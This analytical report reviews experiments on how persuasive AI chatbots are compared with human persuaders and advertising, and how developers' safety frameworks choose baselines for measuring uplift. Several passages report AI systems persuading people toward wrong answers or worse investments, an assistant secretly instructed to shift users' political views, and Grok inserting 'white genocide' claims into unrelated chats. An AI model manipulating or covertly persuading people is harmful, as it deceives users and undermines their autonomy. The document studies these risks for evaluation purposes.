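The AI replied in under a second with messages averaging 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. If each side sent six messages, the AI would send about 1,760 words and a debater about 320, and the debater's partner would wait nine and a half minutes in total.

To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' average message length and speed. It was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version and about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It may still have been slightly more persuasive than the debaters before coaching, who had trailed the normal AI by 6.0 points, but the 4.2-point and 6.0-point gaps come from different experiments.

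The constraint changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The researchers think the important factor is the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, and groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%), and participants mostly couldn't tell when a partner was making things up.

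Whether experts should be compared with the slowed AI or the AI at full speed depends on the claim. The claim that AI argues better than an expert is about the quality of its writing, and the slowed AI's results give little support for it once the experts have been coached. But someone using AI to manipulate people has no reason to slow it down, just as nobody would limit a fuzzer to human typing speed. A dangerous-capability evaluation should therefore count speed as part of the capability and use the AI's lead at full speed.

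The humans, however, should then be as fast as real persuaders can be. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A fundraiser or campaign worker who sends messages for a living could paste in prepared answers, which would close some of the speed gap without any AI. Canvassers with a file of ready-made facts would have been a stronger and more realistic baseline than any in the table.

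The constrained result also helps predict where AI's lead would shrink. For example, the AI could not send 294 words at a time on a platform that allows only short messages.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. In it, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments gave their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

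| Effect against control (points) | Straight afterwards | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

About a seventh of AI's effect remained, while the humans' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The researchers had not planned the follow-up, but the decay is too large for that to matter much.

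An effect of 1.9 points after most of a year is small, though it came from one conversation per person, with a median length of 14 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would start to resist. One experiment with an older model suggests they might resist, at least when the AI is trying to mislead them.

### Truth, lies and repeated rounds

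*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Most of them had a chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had been assigned to argue for.

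People followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' advice 59.9% of the time. But some of them would have chosen the same answer without any advice, so a better starting point is the score of quiz takers who worked alone, who got 70.2% of the questions right.

| Persuader argued for | Change in accuracy with Claude | Change in accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | +12.2 points | +7.8 points |
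| The wrong answer | −15.1 points | −7.8 points |

Claude was about one and a half times as effective as the humans when it told the truth and nearly twice as effective when it lied. The difference may be partly due to the quiz, because when most people already know the answer, there is less room to raise their scores than to lower them.

Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point with each question, which would leave it roughly four points ahead by the tenth. The humans' success rate did not change. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A one-question quiz would therefore have made AI look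 much more persuasive than a ten-question one.

The human baseline was weak in this study. The rules prohibited web searches, so human persuaders had to argue about trivia from memory, whereas someone seriously trying to deceive a stranger would look things up. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so the bonus may not have made them try hard. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 beat these same humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

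### When everyone has the same arguments

Walter's second experiment is the main exception to AI's lead. The aim was to move Americans' views on immigration towards the middle of a seven-point scale. One group talked to GPT-4o, another talked to a layperson who would earn $1 for succeeding, and a third read a list of arguments. GPT-4o and the laypeople had the same list.

| Method | Average move towards the middle | Statistically significant? |
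|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.14 steps | Yes |
| Paid layperson | 0.10 steps | No |
| Static text | 0.24 steps | Yes |

Walter goes a little too far in concluding that the three methods were equally effective because the differences between them were not significant. The human persuaders' effect could have been zero, and the text did best. The experiment also had no untreated control group. It excluded anyone who began at the midpoint, and people who start away from the middle may drift towards it when asked again, so some of the movement might have happened without any persuasion.

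Even so, the published margins of error imply that GPT-4o's advantage over the laypeople was at most about 0.22 steps on the seven-point scale, or a little under 4 points if that scale is stretched to 100. The scales aren't strictly comparable, since nobody could move more than three steps towards the middle. Still, the 8-point AI lead over random laypeople that Hackenburg and colleagues found looks too large to be consistent with this limit.

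The shared list is a likely reason. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more facts, giving everyone the same facts should remove much of its advantage. Similarly, in the long virology exercise in the 2026 novice study, AI users did no better than the control group when both had the key scientific paper. The goal may also have mattered, because arguing someone into the middle means conceding points to the other side, and extra arguments might not help with that. In the chatbot conversations, people who heard more arguments moved less, though this is only a correlation.

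The model alone is a less convincing explanation, because the larger study also included a version of GPT-4o among its AI persuaders, though that version was instructed to use as much information as possible.

### Laypeople and professionals giving financial advice

An investment experiment at the University of Bayreuth shows most directly how the choice of human persuaders affects the result. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund was certain to pay more, but investors had to do some arithmetic to see which. Each investor then chatted with an adviser who had been secretly and randomly assigned to promote one of the funds. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a layperson on a £2.50 commission, or someone who reported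 working as a financial adviser and earned the same commission.

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The last column below is the difference between the previous two columns and measures how far an adviser could steer people.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
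| Layperson | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 34.8% | 53.8 points |

The AI's lead was 22.5 points over laypeople but only 10 points over financial advisers. Only 200 investors met an adviser, so the AI's true lead over advisers could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to more than 20 points. The AI and the advisers did not differ significantly on the most worrying outcome, getting people to choose the worse fund.

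The chatbot had an advantage in knowledge of the funds, which has little to do with rhetoric. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini identified the better fund 99% of the time. Many lay advisers probably didn't know which fund was better, so they couldn't tell whether an honest explanation of the fees would help or hurt their case. Greubel and colleagues ran the AI and human conditions on different days, so investors were not randomly assigned to an AI or a human adviser. But adjusting for differences between the groups of investors barely changed the AI's lead over laypeople.

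Telling investors that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. Among investors for whom the fund with the lower management fee was better, 88% picked it without advice, but fewer than half did when the chatbot promoted the other fund.

### Strangers who type

All these conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and the participants were online volunteers. That is a reasonable test for claims about text-message scams, social media bots or automated customer service, where the human alternative is also a stranger typing. For a claim that AI could replace paid persuaders in those settings, the baseline should be the people an organisation would hire, with their scripts and reference material. Random laypeople are a suitable baseline for the narrower claim that a chatbot is more persuasive than the ordinary users people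 meet online. To show that AI is more persuasive than any human, a study would need the strongest persuaders it could find, working in the medium they know best.

None of these studies did that for persuaders who work by voice or in person. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, while people normally speak at around 150. A spoken debate would remove much of the delay that held the humans back and stop the AI from delivering 300 words in a second. If the volume of information explains AI's lead, the lead should be smaller in speech. Rapport might also help the humans, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening did not increase persuasion.

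They also note that much persuasion by text happens between people who know each other, such as friends or a doctor and a patient, and that such messages can be unusually effective. A two-line message about an election from a friend might be more persuasive than a debating champion with fourteen minutes, but these experiments did not test persuasion between friends.

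## Is AI persuasion stronger or cheaper than ordinary campaigning?

A political campaign can rarely afford a conversation with every voter. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate a 14-minute conversation costs about £33. Showing someone a short YouTube advertisement costs about five cents. For most voters, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is an advertisement or a leaflet. In a survey where people had to watch or chat, newer AI models changed more minds than a campaign advertisement did. But a campaign first has to get people to chat, which is so expensive that advertising is probably still the cheaper way to win support.

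### Exposure and acceptance

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, borrow a two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts or rejects it. The number of people a campaign persuades is therefore:

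people approached × share exposed × effect on those exposed

Most studies of AI persuasion use paid participants, so they measure only the effect on people who talk to a chatbot. To find out how many people would talk to one without being paid, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements for a chatbot on Meta's social networks. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot.

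If each of those conversations raised support for a policy by 5 percentage points, the campaign gained about three supporters. An unskippable advertisement shown to the same 14,523 accounts would gain about seven, even with only a hundredth of the chatbot's effect on each viewer, because everyone would see it. The advertisement would also cost more, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of reaching people.

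### Chatbots against campaign videos

Chen and colleagues ran two trials with 10,417 people in all. In the first, in December 2024, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The share of people supporting the policy rose by 15.5 percentage points with the chatbot and 15.7 with the video. Five weeks later, the gains were 6.9 points with the chatbot and 7.0 with the video. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a teacher called Nicole.

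The second trial, in March 2025, compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Averaged over the issues, the chatbot and the advertisements were within 0.1 points of each other. On a finer measure, a five-point scale of agreement, the advertisements were slightly but significantly ahead.

A year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reported two further studies with 19,145 people and concluded that newer models had become more persuasive than advertisements. The table shows how much support rose for the position that the chatbot or video promoted.

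| Issue | Date | Chatbot (points) | Video (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| College fees for immigrants | March 2025 | 20.3 | 19.1 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | March 2025 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| Transgender people's choice of restroom | March 2025 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
| College fees for immigrants | August 2025 | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a higher minimum wage | August 2025 | 13.6 | 5.9 (adjusted from March) |

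On immigration, the newer chatbots had an effect of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video. Grok 4, the least persuasive of the four models, had an effect of 18.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored 20.3 in March, so the chatbots' lead appeared because the video's effect fell from 19.1 to 13.5, a larger drop than chance would usually produce.

This doesn't undermine the August result, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the video. If the August participants were harder to persuade in general, the newer models had improved. But the figures don't show that chatbots became more persuasive in absolute terms, although the newer ones wrote about twice as much per conversation. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence didn't increase persuasion overall either, which is evidence against the theory that AI persuades mainly through the volume of information.

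The minimum-wage comparison is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers moved them to the control group and used the March estimate of the video's effect. They reweighted that estimate to match the August participants, which reduced it from 9.7 points to 5.9. Without the reweighting, the chatbots' lead would have been 3.9 points instead of 7.7. Reweighting normally makes an estimate less certain, but the reported standard error halved, so there is reason for some caution about the adjusted figure.

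Chen and colleagues left the video advertisement out of the 2026 paper's second study, which had 6,157 participants, because older models had already beaten it. The chatbots' effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These effects aren't comparable with the August video's, because the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, while the video was shown to both supporters and opponents. The paper's only direct, randomised evidence that chatbots beat advertisements therefore comes from one video about one policy, and a better or worse video could have changed the result.

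### Leaflets and past advertisements

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the closest thing to a test against a leaflet. The study covered 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model instead of talking to one. On a 100-point scale of agreement, conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more).

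Those percentages imply an effect of about 7 points for the messages and 10 for the conversations. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read 200 words in about a minute. The messages therefore achieved at least two-thirds of the conversations' effect in roughly a ninth of the time, which matters to a campaign competing for attention. But AI produced both versions, so the experiment measures what conversation adds to text, not whether AI writes better leaflets than campaign staff do.

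*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with advertising less directly. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In a smaller experiment on legalising psychedelics, chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* gives the researchers' benchmark for professional video advertisements on policy issues as about 4.5 points.

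The advertising figures came from earlier studies, not from these experiments. Those studies had different participants, issues and procedures, any of which could account for some of the gap. In the trials by Chen and colleagues, for example, the three advertisements tested in March 2025 moved opinions by about 9 to 13 points when converted to a 100-point scale, two to three times the 4.5-point benchmark. The psychedelics chatbots would have had almost no lead over those advertisements.

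Another problem with the fourfold figure is that it compares an effect on Trump voters, who had plenty of room to move towards Harris, with an average for advertisements. A referee for the journal suggested softening the claim that the chatbots were "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads".

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with advertising. They used a lasting effect of 5 percentage points for both methods, so 20 exposures would produce one extra supporter. The trial's result for college fees was nearer 7 points, which would make both methods about 30% cheaper without changing their relative cost. The trials did not measure votes, so "voter" here means someone who supports the policy in a survey.

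For advertising, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents each, based on what campaign practitioners reported from the 2024 election. They assumed that only 1% of the survey effect would survive in real life, which leaves 0.05 percentage points:

$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per voter

For AI, they tried three ways of recruiting people to chat. A conversation cost $2.39 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, $2.64 through Meta advertisements that offered a $1 reward, and $3.68 through unpaid Meta advertisements. They assumed that the whole survey effect would survive:

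$2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48 per voter, and $3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per voter

The comparison therefore reduces advertising's effect to 1% of its original size but does not reduce AI's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. The 1% was the lowest estimate in their survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. The median was 14% and the highest was 60%.

The table below is a recalculation from their prices and the 5-point effect, not a result they published.

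| Share of survey effect that survives | Advertising, per voter | AI conversation, per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |
| 50% | $2 | $96–$147 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–$7,360 |

The published estimate uses the bottom row for advertising's cost and the top row for AI's. If 14% of the effect remains for both, advertising costs about $7 per voter and AI about $340 to $530. AI costs 48 to 74 times as much whenever the same share of the effect remains for both. Even if all of AI's effect remains, AI is cheaper only if less than about 2% of advertising's effect does.

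The $50 price is also at the high end. According to Google data, unskippable YouTube ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At those prices, advertising costs $5 to $16 per voter even with the 99% cut, which is less than AI costs with no cut.

More persuasive models would not narrow the cost gap with advertising much. The chatbots in the August 2025 trial were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the immigration video. With an advantage of that size, AI would still cost about 32 to 49 times as much as advertising, down from 48 to 74 times. Cheaper computing would help even less, because running the model accounted for only about five cents of the cost of each conversation, and nearly all the rest went to finding people willing to talk.

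### Is the same discount fair to both?

Applying 14% to both methods probably discounts AI too heavily. The experts were estimating the effect of a YouTube advertisement one day after somebody saw it, so the discount has to allow for viewers who look away or think about something else until the advertisement ends. Somebody typing replies to a chatbot is giving it at least some attention, and the cost of recruiting through Meta already covers everyone who ignored the invitation. An equal discount therefore partly double-counts inattention for AI.

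The trial results need hardly any discounting for a campaign on Prolific, because it would be paying the same kind of people to do what they did in the trials. The $48 figure is realistic there, but only on a small scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters.

The Meta figures should be discounted more heavily. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who typed at least one message, but the median participant in their trials typed four or five times. In the campaign that offered a reward, 59% of those who opened the chat typed nothing, and only 73 people typed more than once. Counting only those 73 raises the cost from $53 to about $73 per voter. The transcripts also suggested that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific. Other studies may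 have the same weakness. In the election experiments by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not occur in real political settings.

The discount may also be unfair to advertising. The experts' 14% accounts for fading in the first day, but the 5-point effect comes from a survey taken five weeks later, so the calculation counts some of the fading twice.

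AI should therefore get a smaller discount than advertising, but the size of the difference hardly affects which is cheaper. Even with no discount, AI costs at least $48 per voter, compared with $7 for advertising at the experts' median. AI would be cheaper only if the experts' lowest guess were close to the truth and advertising cost as much as the practitioners said. That is possible, because field experiments have often found that campaign contact has almost no effect on voters.

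Advertising is also easier to expand. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people. That would produce 21,000 supporters if 1% of the effect survived and about 294,000 if 14% did. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 supporters, assuming no discount for the chatbot.

These sums leave out possible damage to a campaign's reputation, which *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines by asking people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them. The sums also leave out cheaper ways of starting a conversation, such as text messages. American campaigns send billions of texts each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some already use AI to hold conversations by text.

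### Persuasion by a chatbot people already use

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to recruit anyone, so the calculation above doesn't apply to it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could achieve. They built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it in place of their usual one. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and at most once per session.

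Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of this group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% had seen the subject mentioned at least once.

Covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, which used an ordinary assistant for the eight weeks, a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues compare the covert effect to the effect of campaign advertisements on how favourably people view a candidate.

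Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. If the entire covert effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them would be about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark is apparently much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. Another test with the same assistant supports this explanation. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, an assistant told to present it favourably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later.

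A small effect could still matter at the scale of a popular chatbot. If the true effect were one percentage point, a company with 100 million users could gain a million supporters without buying advertisements. Having the chatbot raise the subject more often might gain more supporters, but users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

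## Should the baseline change as AI enters ordinary tools?

The voters in the eight-week experiment already used AI assistants, so nobody in the study represented people without AI. AI is entering other baselines too. Search engines now answer many questions with an AI summary, campaigners draft messages with chatbots, and software projects use language models to write fuzzing harnesses. Researchers can still forbid these uses of AI in a control arm, as the Active Site trial did, but that arm will resemble fewer and fewer real users.

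A developer can keep the old baseline, update it, or compare a new system with the strongest publicly available model. The right choice depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Tools from before AI became common | How much has AI added in total? |
| The tools people use today, including AI | What would this release add? |
| The best public or open-weight model | What would withholding this system prevent? |

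### How small steps add up

Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmful task with pre-AI tools, and three successive AI models raise the success rate to 14%, 18% and 22%. The developer allows each release to add no more than 5 percentage points.

| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over pre-AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | |
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
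| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |

If the developer compares each model with the one before, all three stay within the limit. If it compares them with pre-AI tools, the second release exceeds the limit, and the total gain reaches 12 points by the third. After 22 such releases the success rate would be 98%, though no release would have exceeded the limit when compared with the one before. Ratios between successive releases would be even more misleading, because they fall from 1.40 to 1.29 to 1.22, which makes each model look safer than the last. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that the total risk could grow this way undetected.

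Small steps are also hard to detect. By the standard calculation, a trial needs about 145 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 22%. For the same chance of detecting one of the 4-point steps, it needs between about 1,000 and 1,600 in each arm. A developer that ran a trial with 145 people per arm at each release would have a less than 20% chance of detecting each step, and could truthfully report "no significant uplift" three times in a row.

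The fixed baseline also has a weakness, because the developer of the third model can't tell from the 12-point total what to do. Suppose most people still use the first model, while the second is an open-weight model that anyone can download. The third then adds 12 points to what people could do before AI, 8 points to what most people can do now, and 4 points to what a well-informed attacker can do now. Withholding the third model from that attacker would prevent only the 4-point gain. The other 8 points of the total are a reason for measures that don't depend on any one developer, such as DNA screening.

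### AI-written harnesses

A fuzzer is a conventional program, but a language model may now have written its harness. Google began using language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz in 2023. The harness can matter a great deal, because a poor one can leave flaws undiscovered for years, as GStreamer's did.

Suppose a fuzzer finds 40 flaws in a new program when people write its harnesses and 60 when AI writes them, and an AI agent working alone finds 70. The agent finds 30 more flaws than the fuzzer with human-written harnesses and 10 more than the fuzzer with AI-written ones. An evaluator who called the fuzzer with AI-written harnesses a "non-AI baseline" would overlook the 20 extra flaws it found because of AI. But if those harnesses are public, attackers can use them too, so 10 is the right figure for what the agent adds today.

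Evaluators who want a truly non-AI fuzzer can recover a project's pre-2023 harnesses from its version history. Those harnesses may not work with the current code, though. Evaluators could test an old version of the program instead, but its flaws may since have become public, so the AI agent could have learned about them in training.

### What the safety frameworks say

OpenAI uses both fixed and moving baselines. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so this threshold roughly measures the total help that AI has added.

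The same framework lets OpenAI ease its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened and judge that easing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Competitors' models can also affect decisions without this procedure, because OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from them, among other factors, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

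In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still applying the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, uses two different baselines for biology. A model belongs in the lowest tier if it has little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", with no date given, and in the next tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Because search engines now include AI, a model could qualify for both tiers if it were hardly better than today's search engines but much better than those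 of 2021.

Anthropic has moved further towards judging its models alongside its competitors'. Its original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends industry-wide standards but states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some of Anthropic's safeguards don't depend on competitors, including its current protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons.

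The policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by pointing to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

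If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the company's risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Anthropic's policy also has a fixed baseline, but it includes AI. One threshold concerns models that could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A footnote defines the baseline for this threshold as a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023", the year GPT-4 came out.

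Williams and colleagues collected the corresponding passages from other companies' frameworks in October 2025:

| Company | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Google DeepMind | For security levels, public models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
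| Meta | Whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |

All four baselines move as other companies release models. Meta's is the hardest to exceed. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, an attacker could use either, so neither would be essential, as Meta's test requires. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

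Few companies have a limit like the 5-point one in the invented example. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on how clearly they defined the risk they would tolerate, and none reached 25%. Without a stated maximum, even a company that measured the full 12 points would have no rule for deciding whether that was too much.

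### Should safeguards depend on competitors?

The main argument for easing safeguards is that strict ones achieve little if attackers can use another company's model. Strict safeguards also cost money and may drive away legitimate customers. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

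This argument assumes that attackers would switch models. Suppose 100 people want to carry out the task from the earlier example. One company's safeguards keep its users at the pre-AI success rate of 10%, while users of a competitor's unguarded model succeed 18% of the time. If only 40 of the 100 know about the competitor's model and use it, about 13 people succeed. If the first company then drops its safeguards and its model also gives an 18% success rate, 18 people succeed, so the company has added about five successes by matching a model that was already available. Attackers might also do better with two unguarded models than with one if the models have different strengths.

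The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever other chatbots do, so a second careless company puts more people at risk.

A company would also need to know how capable and how well protected its competitor's model is. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder because many of its safeguards may be secret. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to underestimate them.

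Even with perfect information, the least careful company could set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor limits this, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's. But a third company without one could still lead both to lower theirs. Competitor clauses therefore seem defensible only for misuse that attackers could carry out just as easily with a model they already know about. The clearest case is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, whereas a company can still add safeguards to a model it hosts.

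### Keeping a usable control group

The simplest way to see the total gain is to keep the same reference group through every release, with the same tasks, time limits and tools. Conventional software is easy to keep fixed because evaluators can store a particular version. They can also store an open-weight model from 2023, which makes it a more stable reference than a hosted chatbot, which its developer may change or withdraw.

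The internet is much harder to keep fixed. Anthropic has described a control group limited to "2023 level online resources". *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes this phrase and warns that AI now generates online content as well as search results. Researchers can block search engines and sites, but they can't remove every page a chatbot wrote or erase what participants have already learned from chatbots.

To avoid the problem, a developer might add up the gains from successive comparisons, 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, but the errors accumulate too. If each gain has a margin of error of ±3 points and the trials are independent, the total has a margin of about ±5.2. Adding the gains also requires assuming that the three trials recruited similar people. A direct comparison with the fixed baseline avoids both problems.

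A better design uses two control arms, one with pre-AI tools and one with the tools people use today, and a third arm with the new system. With arms of equal size, this needs 50% more participants than an ordinary two-arm trial. In the invented example, three arms of 145 people each would probably detect the 12-point total but not the latest 4-point step. Automated tests of the old and new models could provide evidence about the step for less money, although they wouldn't show how much either model helps a person.

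If a control arm forbids AI, evaluators also need to check whether participants complied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that participants in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but people in an AI trial can open a chatbot when they get home. Suppose a quarter of the control arm secretly used AI and benefited as much as the group given AI. The control arm's success rate would rise from 10% to 13%, and the measured gain would fall from 12 points to 9. If 60% did so, the measured gain would be 4.8 points, just under the 5-point limit.

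Researchers can monitor the computers they provide, but they mostly have to ask participants about AI use at home. Participants are more likely to admit it if the survey is anonymous and they have already been paid. Excluding those who admit it would bias the result, because they may be the most determined participants or the ones who were struggling. It is better to keep everyone and divide the measured gain by the difference between the arms in the share of people who used AI. In the example, everyone in the AI arm and a quarter of the control arm used it, so the true gain is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 points. This works only if the AI people used at home was about as helpful as the system in the trial.

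A control arm that allows today's tools doesn't have this problem because its members may use AI openly. But researchers have to record which models they used and when, since a company may replace its chatbot halfway through an eight-week trial.

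## Which figures should developers have to report?

A well-designed control arm is of little use to outsiders if the developer publishes only its conclusion. The most detailed standard for reporting these tests is voluntary and covers only chemistry and biology. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety reporting by AI developers, but the reporting requirements in the California and New York laws don't mention baselines.

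### What the STREAM standard asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for the model reports that companies publish alongside new models. Five of the criteria concern baselines. A report earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for also giving all or most of the rest.

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the test | Number of people and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
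| How they scored | An average or similar figure | Margin of error, and any differences from the AI's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Incentives, and time actually spent |
| Why there is no human score | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| What replaces the human score | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |

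Developers have to include all this information in the model report itself. They get no credit for a human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the test.

STREAM grades how developers report their tests, so a poor test can earn full marks if the report describes it honestly. It also applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a model completes on its own, and its human baseline is usually a group of experts. A report could therefore meet every criterion without revealing what a novice could do with a search engine, which is the baseline needed to measure uplift. An appendix gives preliminary advice on trials with people, such as making clear what a small trial could not have detected.

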